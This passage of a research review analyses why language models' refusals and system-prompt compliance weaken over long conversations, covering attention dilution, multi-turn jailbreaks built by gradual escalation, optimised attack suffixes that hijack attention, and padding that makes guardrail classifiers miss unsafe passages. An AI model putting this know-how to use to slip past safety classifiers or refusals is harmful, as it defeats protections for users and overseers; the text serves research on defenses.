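Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other methods on LLaMA2-chat-70B. One, repetition, inserted the system prompt again before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, ran the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerated the difference between the two predictions. All three improved compliance with the system prompt, but they also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, especially at higher strengths. For the same loss of accuracy, split-softmax did as well as repetition or better. When the loss was small, split-softmax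 was more effective early in the conversation and repetition was more effective later, though repetition used up much of the context. Classifier-free guidance worked very well on the first turn but became less effective after that.

These results support a role for attention, but they don't establish that its decline caused the drift, because strengthening a prompt may help regardless of why the model stopped following it. Xiang tested this more directly by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the context length, enough to cancel dilution in a head with uniform attention. In one of the last layers of trained Pythia-160m, this lowered the decay exponent from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's trace faded much more slowly. An equal boost to the text just after the prompt lowered the exponent only to 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to cause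 much of the fading in this model. But the boost to the prompt also made the model 16% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity.

The effect on behaviour was less clear. Xiang told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to answer only in French, then asked it in English for a story, one chapter per turn. Without a boost in attention to the system prompt, the model stayed in French for all eight turns in 25 of 32 conversations. That rose to 29 with the stronger of two boosts that grew during the conversation, and to 28 with a constant boost of the same average size. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, extra attention helped, but it didn't need to grow with the conversation.

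Some evidence suggests that lost attention cannot explain all drift. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's style and subject matter, describes a method that adjusts the model's internal vectors at every token instead of relying on an instruction in the transcript, so there is no instruction to lose attention. In ten-turn conversations, the method still scored 0.65 lower from the second turn onwards than on the same requests asked separately. Training on long contexts reduced the drift. Something about the accumulated conversation evidently weakens the intended behaviour even when the signal for it is renewed at every token.

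None of these experiments tested an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which drifts from its safety instructions becomes easier to jailbreak, but their 100 prompts covered things such as language, format and character. Models may follow safety instructions differently. A model told to speak French during an English conversation has to avoid slipping into English in every sentence, whereas an instruction to refuse matters only when a harmful request arrives, and safety training already encourages the model to refuse.

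### Distance and rotary position encoding

Dilution depends on how much text there is, not on where the system prompt appears. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* that distance also weakens attention. They studied reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and found that the share of attention on the user's input fell as the reasoning grew longer. They attribute this partly to rotary position encoding, which many current models use to represent the order of tokens.

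Rotary encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance τ between the two tokens:

$$\text{score}(\tau) \propto \sum_j A_j \cos(\theta_j \tau + \varphi_j)$$

Here θ<sub>*j*</sub> is the speed at which pair *j* rotates, while *A<sub>j</sub>* and φ<sub>*j*</sub> depend on the content of the query and key. When two matching tokens are close together, the cosines are mostly positive and add up. At long distances, the pairs have rotated by very different amounts, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel and the score falls on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that the attention weight of early instructions must approach zero, because the instructions' scores shrink while the number of competing tokens rises.

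An individual head can behave differently from the average over many pairs. If it has learned to rely on pairs that turn slowly, it can match a token near the start of the context almost as well as a recent one. After 8,000 tokens, a pair that turns by a hundred-thousandth of a radian per token has turned by only 0.08 radians, and its cosine is still 0.997, while a pair that turns by one radian per token has gone round more than 1,200 times.

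The conclusion also overstates the effect of cancellation on the weights. If positive and negative terms cancel, the score approaches zero, but softmax uses the exponential of the score, which approaches one. The early token loses whatever advantage it had over an average token, and ordinary dilution still applies. It could receive less weight than nearby tokens only if they had higher scores.

If distance caused a large additional loss, attention to a prompt would fall faster than dilution alone would cause. Xiang tested this in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses rotary encoding. In the first layer, attention to the prompt fell on average as much as expected from dilution up to 2,048 tokens, with swings of about 30% in either direction. In the second layer, it fell slightly more slowly than expected. Rotary encoding may have caused the swings, but Xiang found no sign of an extra decline at these lengths.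 Wu and colleagues' own measurements are compatible with dilution alone.

### Attention to the first tokens

The first token in the context often receives the most attention. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in most layers, the first token of a 4,096-token text often received more than half of the last token's attention, averaged over 256 texts. Only the two lowest layers were a clear exception. Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink.

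The attention on the first token has little to do with its meaning, so it doesn't show that the model is attending to the system prompt, which also stands at the start. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token has no earlier tokens to take information from, while every later token can attend to it, which makes it a convenient fixed point. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that this token need not be a special start-of-text marker and that its value vectors are unusually small. A head that puts most of its weight there therefore produces little output.

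Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token is useful. Attention mixes information between tokens, and after many layers their vectors could become too similar to tell apart. When a head has nothing useful to add, it can avoid this mixing by sending its spare attention to the first token.

The first token can't carry information about a safety instruction that comes after it, so attention to this token, the attention sink, doesn't help the model refuse. It can, however, distort measurements of attention decay. Suppose the system prompt receives 60% of the attention, with 50 points on its first token and 10 on the actual instructions. If the instructions drop to 1 point and the first token stays at 50, the total falls only to 51%, although the instructions have lost nine tenths of their attention. A study that sums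 attention over the whole prompt, as Li and colleagues did, could miss most of the loss.

Xiang found this kind of discrepancy in Pythia-160m. Early in training, attention to the prompt predicted fairly well how quickly the prompt's trace would fade. Later in training, sinks dominated the attention weights and the prediction failed. The sinks did not cause the fading, which had set in before they formed. The share of attention an early instruction receives is therefore a rough guide to how much it still affects a trained model.

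### Drift and reminders in newer models

Recent models still follow system prompts less closely as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. In 14-turn conversations, each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms came across, from 0 to 54. Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end.

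Leins and colleagues then tested several kinds of reminder across 1,200 conversations. Each reminder appeared just before one of the model's replies and disappeared from the transcript afterwards. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the decline by 35 to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stick to the system prompt slowed it by 22 to 27%. No method stopped the decline, but the most effective one slowed it by 87%. In that version, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with the earlier ratings and wrote a specific correction.

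Repeating the description helped, as expected if distance or dilution had weakened the original. A new copy next to the latest message has little text after it to compete for the model's attention. The continued decline is weaker evidence against the attention explanation than it seems, because each rating covered two of the student's replies and a reminder affected at most one of them. The specific corrections are harder to interpret because they gave the model new information about what had gone wrong. Their success can't be due only to renewed attention to the original prompt.

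Other studies of reminders report similar results. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off after some turns, and treats reminders as a way to shift the level at which it settles. This is compatible with dilution, since in the earlier example with equal scores, the system prompt loses nine percentage points of attention at the second turn but only about 0.3 at the tenth. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) presents a system that stores long-standing instructions separately from the growing history and supplies them with each new input. In its worked example, the user asks for every reply to begin with the letter "r". Both the new system and an ordinary one complied on the first turn and failed on the fourth, but only the new system complied on the tenth. One conversation is weak evidence, and the new system's failure on the fourth turn suggests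 that repeating an instruction with each input doesn't guarantee compliance.

Wu and colleagues tested safety reminders on Qwen3 models that had been reasoning at length, using three existing types of attack. Just before the answer, they added a fixed safety reminder, a repeat of the user's input, or nothing. On average, Qwen3-8B refused 56.8% of the harmful requests with nothing added, 63.6% with the reminder and 61.8% with the repeated input. The figures for Qwen3-14B were 53.8%, 60.1% and 58.5%. These tests used single requests followed by long reasoning, so they only roughly approximate a long conversation.

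Because the safety reminder was also new to the context, its effect shows that a late instruction can increase refusals, but not that an earlier one had lost its influence. Repeating the input is more informative on this point because refusals rose even though no safety instruction was added. Perhaps the model gave more weight to the harmful request when it appeared again. On mathematics and logic problems with distracting text, the safety reminder slightly reduced accuracy, while repeating the problem raised it by about three percentage points.

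### Conversations without a safety prompt

A model does not necessarily become less safe as the influence of its system prompt fades. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to assign fictional characters to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They generated dialogues of more than 100 turns and asked the models test questions at different points. The longest dialogues were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within each model's context window.

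As the dialogues went on, the models played their characters less convincingly and behaved more like the same models with no character assigned. At the start, models in character answered more unsafe questions than they did without a character. After many turns, their refusal rate rose close to what it was without a character. The character prompt had weakened the refusals that the models learned in training, and those refusals returned as the prompt's influence faded.

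Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause, though they did not measure attention. Length was not the only factor, because characters faded faster in conversations about practical tasks than in conversations about the character, even after allowing for the number of tokens. The unsafe questions were also plain requests, with no attacker building up to them. Still, when a system prompt stops working, the model seems to return to the behaviour it learned in training.

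If the same applies to safety instructions, a model that loses them should become about as easy to jailbreak as it would be without them. Attention decay could then remove only the protection the system prompt added, which may be substantial for some products. The benefit Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn tests also suggests that safety instructions still have some effect over several turns.

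Many of the largest gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates appear where the model had no early safety instructions to lose track of. Conley and Chang tested Gemini 3 Pro and the other closed models without an operator's system prompt, so the conversations contained no such instructions unless the developers had added hidden ones.

A broader version of the attention explanation could still apply to these cases, because the harmful request is also part of the context and can receive a smaller share of attention as the conversation grows.

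## How attention moves away from the harmful request itself

If a model gives too little attention to the words that make a request harmful, it might answer as if the request were harmless, even with no system prompt.

### From lower attention to a missed refusal

According to this explanation, attention to the harmful words falls, the model's internal signal of harm weakens as a result, and the refusal never starts. Suppose a model represents harmfulness as a direction *u* in its internal vectors, so that a vector pointing further along *u* carries a stronger signal of harm. At the last position before the reply, the set *H* of harmful words contributes this much to the signal from one attention head:

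$$h = \sum_{j \in H} \alpha_j\,(v_j \cdot u)$$

Here α<sub>*j*</sub> is the attention weight on a word and *v<sub>j</sub>* is its value vector. Other text in the conversation can take weight from the harmful words, which lowers *h*. If the model has learned to refuse only when *h* passes some threshold, a gradual loss of attention could stop it from refusing. For example, if *v<sub>j</sub>* · *u* is 1 for each harmful word and their combined weight falls from 18% to 5%, *h* falls from 0.18 to 0.05. A model with a threshold of 0.10 would refuse at 0.18 and comply at 0.05.

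The sum leaves out what other tokens add to the signal. A conversation that stays close to a dangerous subject might keep the signal strong even as attention to the request falls. Earlier text also changes the vectors of the words after it, so *v<sub>j</sub>* · *u* could drop in a context that makes the request look innocent, even if the attention weights stay the same. Evidence for the explanation has to show both that the weights fall and that this weakens the signal.

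### Attention in successful and failed dialogues

Du, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, looked for the fall in attention to the harmful request in Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023. For each of 100 harmful questions, they used other models to write five user messages that moved gradually from a harmless question to the harmful one. Llama answered the messages in order, and human judges found that it complied with the last question in 22 of the 100 dialogues.

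To find out which parts of the transcript the fifth reply drew on, Du and colleagues averaged the attention weights on each input token *k* over all 32 layers, the 32 heads in each layer, and the tokens of the reply from the second to the last:

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\ \frac{1}{32 \times 32}\sum_{l=1}^{32}\sum_{h=1}^{32} \alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,k}$$

where *m* is the number of tokens in the reply. They then added up the scores within each message. The last question received less attention in the 22 successful dialogues than in the 78 failed ones, with a p-value of 4.38 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. If the two groups were really alike, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

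In both groups, the user's first message received the most attention and the three middle messages received almost none. The model's earlier replies received more than the middle messages, which Du and colleagues take as a sign that the replies influence the final answer more. The first message's high score is probably at least partly an attention-sink effect, since the message comes at the start of the transcript.

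The study compares successes with failures and changes nothing inside the model, so it does not show that lower attention to the harmful request caused the compliance. Complying may instead lower the attention. Du and colleagues left out the first token of each reply, and by the second token a model has often already started to refuse or comply. A refusal usually names what it refuses, so the model may attend to the last question while writing it, whereas a long, helpful answer may draw more on the earlier replies.

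The transcripts may also have differed before the last question. If the model answered the first four messages at length in the successful dialogues but refused some of them in the failed ones, the successful transcripts would be longer, and the last question would get a smaller share of the attention for that reason alone. The harmful aims also differed between the two groups, so some final questions may have been shorter or less explicit than others.

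In another example from Du and colleagues, the model refused a question sent alone but complied when the same question came as the fifth message of a dialogue. In the dialogue, attention to the word for the target of the planned crime fell from 11% to 2%, and attention to the word for the crime itself fell from 7% to 3%. But attention to a harmless adjective in the same question fell from 8% to 2%, a steeper drop than for the word for the crime. The whole question lost attention, not just the harmful words, as simple dilution would predict.

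One hypothesis is that Llama 2 works like a classifier on harmful questions, giving a standard refusal once it detects enough harm, without analysing the question further. In a long dialogue, the harmful words would then fall below the detection threshold. The evidence offered is that similar models refuse in very similar wording. However, safety training that rewards a standard wording would produce the same similarity whatever triggers the refusal.

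### The same fall in single messages

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention just before the first token of the reply, so the reply itself could not have influenced the result. For head *h* in layer *l*, they divided the share of attention on the harmful request during an attack, *p<sub>a</sub>*, by its share when the request stood alone, *p<sub>b</sub>*:

$$\text{ar}^{h,l} = \frac{p_a^{h,l}}{p_b^{h,l}}$$

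A ratio of 0.3 means that the request has 30% of the attention it had without the attack.

They applied this to 100 harmful requests and four open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The first attack automatically adds text after the request and revises that text until the model complies. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of the process to 0.3 at the end, and it also fell on the other three models. The added text stayed the same length throughout, so its length could explain the initial drop from 1 to 0.8, but the rest of the decline must have come from its content.

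Two other types of attack gave similar results. One wraps the request in an automatically refined prompt, and the other puts many examples of compliance before it. Hu and colleagues took finished attacks and replaced some or all of the added text with placeholders. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. But placeholders give an attention head very little to attend to, and almost any meaningful text in their place might have drawn attention from the request. Harmless text of the same length would be a better comparison.

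Most of these attacks consist of a single message. The one built from examples is closest to a conversation because it gives the model a history of earlier exchanges. Attention evidently moves away from the harmful request in single messages too, so this can explain the gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks only if the shift grows over several turns. Testing this would require comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same aims.

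### Sharpening attention

If the loss of attention causes the failure, giving the attention back should restore the refusal. Hu and colleagues tried to do this with attention sharpening, which makes a head concentrate on fewer of the prompt's tokens. The method divides each token's attention score *s<sub>i</sub>* by a temperature *T* below 1 before applying the softmax function, and keeps the prompt's total share of attention, *S*, unchanged:

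$$\alpha'_i = S\,\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/T)}$$

They collected attacks that had already succeeded on each model and ran them again with sharpening. To check ordinary quality, they gave the models 805 everyday requests and had GPT-4 compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the tested model did better. All figures are in per cent:

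| Model | Attack success, unchanged | Attack success, sharpened | Win rate, unchanged | Win rate, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 75 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 53 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 47 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 | 28 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Average | 100 | 51 | 83.2 | 80.7 |

Sharpening roughly halved the success rate and lowered the average win rate by about two and a half points. However, the success rate started at 100% because the test contained only attacks that had worked. Almost any change to the model would make some of them fail, particularly those tuned closely to its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues did rerun one of the attacks with the sharpened models as its target, and report that sharpening still offered protection. SmoothLLM, an existing defence that makes random changes to the prompt, cut the average success rate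 to 29% but also lowered the win rate to 66.1%.

Sharpening also doesn't necessarily return attention to the harmful request. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and changes the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which shifts attention from the other two tokens to the one that already had the most. If the first token were part of the attack and the second were the harmful request, sharpening would halve the attention on the request.

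Hu and colleagues suggest that sharpening sometimes concentrates attention on the request, which triggers a refusal, and sometimes on the text around it, which makes the model lose track of the request and give no useful answer. The attack fails either way, but only the restored refusals would support the idea that the model had overlooked the harm. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant answers would show how often each occurs.

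Repeating the request just before the answer may be a more direct way to restore attention to it. Wu and colleagues found a small rise in refusals when they did this, which suggests that it helps somewhat, at least after long reasoning.

### A formula for tipping points

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict when a model's output turns from good to bad. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they attributed the change to attention that spreads too thin. They have since extended the theory in several papers. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* reported on a version published in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026.

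The theory reduces a conversation to three vectors. *C* represents the conversation so far, *B* desirable output and *D* undesirable output. In the simplest case, a single attention head represents the whole model and uses the vectors directly as queries, keys and values. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) uses one such head per layer and also leaves out learned matrices and token positions. At each step, the next output is whichever of *B* and *D* has the larger dot product with the head's output.

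Suppose the model has already produced *n* pieces of good output. The latest piece supplies the query, so the opening conversation has an attention weight proportional to e<sup>*B*·*C*</sup> and each good piece has one proportional to e<sup>*B*·*B*</sup>. The next piece is bad if

$$e^{B\cdot C}\; C\cdot(D-B)\; +\; n\, e^{B\cdot B}\; B\cdot(D-B) \;>\; 0$$

The first term is the pull of the opening conversation towards bad output, and the second is the pull of the good output since then. When the first is negative and the second positive, the balance changes at

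$$n^* = \frac{C\cdot(D-B)}{B\cdot(B-D)}\,\exp\big(B\cdot(C-B)\big)$$

which is the formula that Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, use to predict a delayed change. If the opening conversation is already closer to *D* than to *B*, the bad output comes at once. If it is closer to *B*, the output starts out good and later turns bad only if *B* · *D* is greater than *B* · *B*. That requires *D* to be a longer vector than *B*. Otherwise the output stays good.

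For example, let *C* · *B* = 2, *C* · *D* = 1, *B* · *B* = 1 and *B* · *D* = 1.5. Then *n*\* is 2e, or about 5.4, so the output turns bad after six good pieces. The opening conversation had been keeping the output good, but its share of the attention falls from 73% after one good piece to 31% after six, which is no longer enough.

This is also dilution, but it gives harmful text a different role than Du and colleagues do. They propose that attention to harmful words protects the model by triggering a refusal. The formula has no separate step for detecting harm, so attention to text that resembles bad output only makes more bad output likely. A harmful request could therefore receive plenty of attention and still push the model towards compliance.

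### How far the formula has been tested

In *Fusion-fission forecasts*, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven open-weight models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters. They asked the models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, with a question about the capital of France as a control. In 19 of 21 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the change to bad output would be immediate or delayed. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) gives the result as 18 of 19, which matches the paper's figure after excluding two cases close to the boundary.

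The test checks only whether the change comes immediately or later, and does not compare *n*\* with the actual number of steps. The predictions may also match the observations partly because of how the change is defined. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) defines the observed change by comparing the same kinds of dot products that the formula uses for its prediction, rather than by the meaning of the text.

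A more independent check used six small models, with Claude and human readers classifying the generated sentences by meaning. The prediction matched their classifications in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicted an immediate change. "Bad" sentences included incorrect, irrelevant and garbled ones as well as harmful ones, so a small model that only rambled would count as having tipped. All seven models in the larger test were base models without safety training, so neither test involved a learned refusal.

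Johnson and Huo added back some of the parts that the theory leaves out by building a full transformer layer with ten attention heads. They ran it with 50 sets of random weights, and it produced bad output after 5.1 steps on average, compared with four in the simple theory. This suggests that the extra parts need not disrupt the mechanism, but random weights cannot stand in for weights that safety training has adjusted.

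The evidence from commercial chatbots is weaker still. In *Competition for attention*, Johnson and Huo explain that the full transcripts were not public, so they matched the formula's general predictions to published findings about ChatGPT-4o. They did not calculate a tipping point for ChatGPT and check it. Europa Press nevertheless reports that tests of leading chatbots showed exactly the patterns of behaviour that the formula suggests.

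Johnson and Huo's test on real conversations used far more data, with 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply increased with the proportion of undesirable content earlier in the conversation (an odds ratio of 4.7) and after an undesirable message from the user (2.7). The length of the conversation made no measurable difference. Johnson and Huo argue that only a theory like theirs predicts this ranking of the three factors. But the two odds ratios are hard to compare because a proportion of the history and a single message are different kinds of quantity. The analysis also used message labels and did not measure attention, so much the same pattern could appear if earlier replies acted as a precedent for later ones.

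Europa Press describes another test, in which Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, violence and self-harm in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. Length is unlikely to explain this, since the questions were the same. The result shows that earlier turns can matter a great deal, though many explanations besides competition for attention would predict that.

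### From attention weights to causes

Averaging attention over every head in a model can hide changes in the heads that matter for refusal. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. If only one of them detected harmful requests, and its attention to such a request fell from 60% to 5%, the average would drop by only about 0.05 percentage points. The average could also fall sharply because of heads that have nothing to do with refusal.

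Attention weights also don't reflect the size or direction of the value vectors they multiply. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, about eight times as long. The model can also get information about the harmful subject from an earlier reply that discusses it, even when it no longer attends to the original words.

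Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used a measure that includes the values. They studied single messages in which an automated attack had added unintelligible text to a harmful request, mainly on the small model Gemma2-2B. For a stretch of text *T*, they added up the vectors *Y<sub>i</sub>* that its tokens contribute through all the heads of a layer, and compared the sum with the layer's total attention output *Y* at the last position before the reply:

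$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens sum to one. In some layers, the attack text accounted for almost the whole output, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The attack text contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including random characters, harmless sentences and hand-written jailbreak instructions. The hand-written instructions are closer to ordinary conversation, so the near-total loss of the request's contribution may be specific to optimised text.

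To test for causation, Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped the last few formatting tokens before the reply from attending to the attack text, without changing the prompt. Almost all of the successful attacks then failed. Most still failed when the reply began with words of agreement, so the attack text was doing more than getting the model to begin by agreeing. The researchers also used activation patching on pairs of attacks on the same request, one successful and one failed. They copied the attention outputs at those final positions from the successful attack to the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed.

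These experiments show that information passing through attention causes the jailbreak, which comparing attention weights could not establish. But they do not separate the loss of a signal that the request is harmful from an added push to comply. Blocking attention to the attack text removes whatever that text contributes, but it also increases attention to the request because the remaining weights must still sum to one. Patching also transfers both changes together.

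Researchers can also ablate a head, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average output on other text, and check whether the model still refuses. This would help find the heads that refusal depends on, although removing a head can disrupt other abilities, and the remaining heads may compensate for the loss. Measuring attention to the harmful request in those heads would then be much more informative than averaging it over all 1,024.

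A researcher could test this explanation in conversations by taking a request that the model refuses on its own but answers on the fifth turn. They would raise the attention on the request in the relevant heads while keeping the transcript and value vectors the same. If the model then refused, too little attention to the request would be part of why it had complied. If it still complied, the conversation must have changed how the model represents the request or made compliance more likely in some other way.

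## What length does on its own

If refusals fail because attention spreads too thin, extra text should weaken them even when the text is harmless and there is no conversation. Researchers test this by padding a request that the model usually refuses with increasing amounts of neutral text, while keeping the request's wording and the number of attempts the same. The prompt contains no earlier replies that could act as a precedent, and it normally states the harmful aim openly. If the model then refuses less often, the cause must be either the length of the added text or something else about it.

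### How padding can mislead

The subject of the padding can matter as much as its length. An article about propaganda might give a model material for a disinformation task, or make the task look like research. Experimenters can check for this by comparing relevant text with unrelated text or random words of the same length. To isolate the effect of length, they also have to keep the harmful aim equally easy to find. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) uses contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, but the model has to piece each aim together from scattered fragments, so its answers depend on more than length.

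The position of the padding matters too. Padding before the request separates the request from the system prompt but leaves it next to the reply, while padding after the request separates it from the reply. Padding before the request is closer to a real conversation, where the newest message comes last.

Long inputs can also make a model worse at everything. If it loses track of the task, it produces nothing harmful, and a judge may record a safe reply. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of harmful tasks and manages to carry out a share *c* of those it accepts. The share of harmful tasks it completes is then

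$$H = (1-r)\,c$$

If *r* falls from 80% to 40% while *c* falls from 80% to 20%, *H* drops from 16% to 12%. The model looks slightly safer even though it refuses half as often. Testing the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty gives an estimate of *c*, which helps separate the two effects.

### Dilution in safety classifiers

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) is the experiment that best separates dilution from length, though it tested safety filters, known as guardrail classifiers, rather than chat models. It covered 13 open-weight classifiers, two of them in both a strict and a lenient setting. The researchers placed a safe or unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words (roughly 340 to 44,000 tokens, at four tokens for every three English words). To keep the padding neutral, they discarded any Wikipedia text that a panel of classifiers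 had flagged.

The table gives the share of passages that the 13 classifiers flagged, on average, with the lenient settings left out:

| Words | Tokens (approx.) | Unsafe passages flagged (%) | Safe passages flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 340 | 76.0 | 14.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,400 | 63.7 | 13.5 |
| 4,096 | 5,500 | 44.9 | 15.4 |
| 16,384 | 22,000 | 32.6 | 14.1 |
| 32,768 | 44,000 | 25.1 | 13.6 |

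In the longest texts, the classifiers on average flagged unsafe passages less than twice as often as safe ones, but results varied widely between classifiers. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. WildGuard's rate fell partly because about 40% of its outputs at the greatest length no longer followed the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

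In this condition, lengthening the text also makes the unsafe passage a smaller part of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues added a second condition, in which they repeated the unsafe passage until it filled the text. Detection then fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a loss of 18 points, compared with 51 in the first condition. If the two effects add up, length accounts for about a third of the 51-point loss and dilution for the rest.

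This split is approximate. Repetition gives a classifier many chances to detect the same passage, which may hide some of the drop in detection that length causes. But the share of the text that was unsafe also predicted detection in the first condition. When an unsafe prompt made up at least 50% of the text, the classifiers caught 73.7% of cases, compared with 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

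Classifiers checking a user's prompt also did 31 points worse when the passage was in the middle of a 16,384-word text than when it was at either end. In the shortest texts, the difference was only seven points. Padding on the same subject as the passage raised detection by two to four points. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to the risk.

### From attention to a wrong verdict

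Chen and colleagues traced the failure inside six of the classifiers by measuring attention at the last token before the verdict. The unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts. The texts grew 128-fold, so the share would have fallen much further if every token had received the same attention score. The classifiers evidently scored the passage higher than the padding, but not by enough to keep its share steady.

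They then looked at the logits, the scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word. The verdict depends on the margin between two of them:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A classifier labels a text "unsafe" when its margin is positive. As attention to the passage fell, the margin shrank in all six classifiers, and in several it was often negative at the greatest length. When the passage filled the text, its share of attention did not fall and the margin did not shrink systematically. In the padded texts, attention, margin and detection were still correlated after Chen and colleagues controlled for length, with partial correlations between 0.56 and 0.83.

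To test whether attention was a cause, they changed the classifiers' attention in texts of about 8,000 words or more. Blocking attention to the padding raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Multiplying attention to the unsafe passage by eight in the 5% of heads that picked it out most consistently raised detection by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Too little attention in those consistent heads therefore causes some of the missed detections. But increasing it helped less than a third as much as blocking attention to the padding, so the padding probably interferes in other ways too.

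As a control, Chen and colleagues replaced the unsafe passage with an equal amount of padding, and the classifiers still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Some of their correct verdicts on the full texts may therefore have had nothing to do with the passage, which suggests that they relied on it less than the detection rate implies.

The simplest remedy is to split a long text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any chunk fails. A second remedy applies attention sharpening, like that of Hu and colleagues, to the selected heads. Chen and colleagues chose each remedy's settings based on the text's length and whether it was a prompt or a reply. The table shows the results on texts they had not used for this purpose. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe passages caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

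| Method | F1 for unsafe passages (%) | False alarms on safe passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 64.9 | 16.9 |
| Sharpened attention | 76.4 | 21.9 |
| Chunks | 82.0 | 29.4 |

Classifying text in chunks works better but takes up to three times as much computation, and each extra chunk adds a chance of a false alarm. With 64-word chunks, the classifiers wrongly flagged 75% of the longest safe texts. Splitting a conversation would also make it harder to recognise an aim that no single chunk reveals.

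The same dilution occurs when the padding is ordinary conversation. Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with real chat logs and reran six classifiers. Detection fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 44.0% at about 2,000 words and 27.3% at 32,768.

A chat model mainly has to answer the latest message, while a classifier has to search the whole text for anything unsafe. Dilution may therefore weaken a chat model's refusals less, or only at greater lengths, so refusals need to be tested separately.

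### Refusals and ability in padded tasks

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, padded tasks for AI agents, models that work through a series of steps with tools such as web search or email. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, and chose its easiest version, which gives detailed instructions. In the main experiment, they put random tokens after the task description:

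| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200,000 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

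The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell with 200,000 tokens of padding. The abstract gives a rate of about 10%, but the main text says that the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. Either way, Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks at that length, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker.

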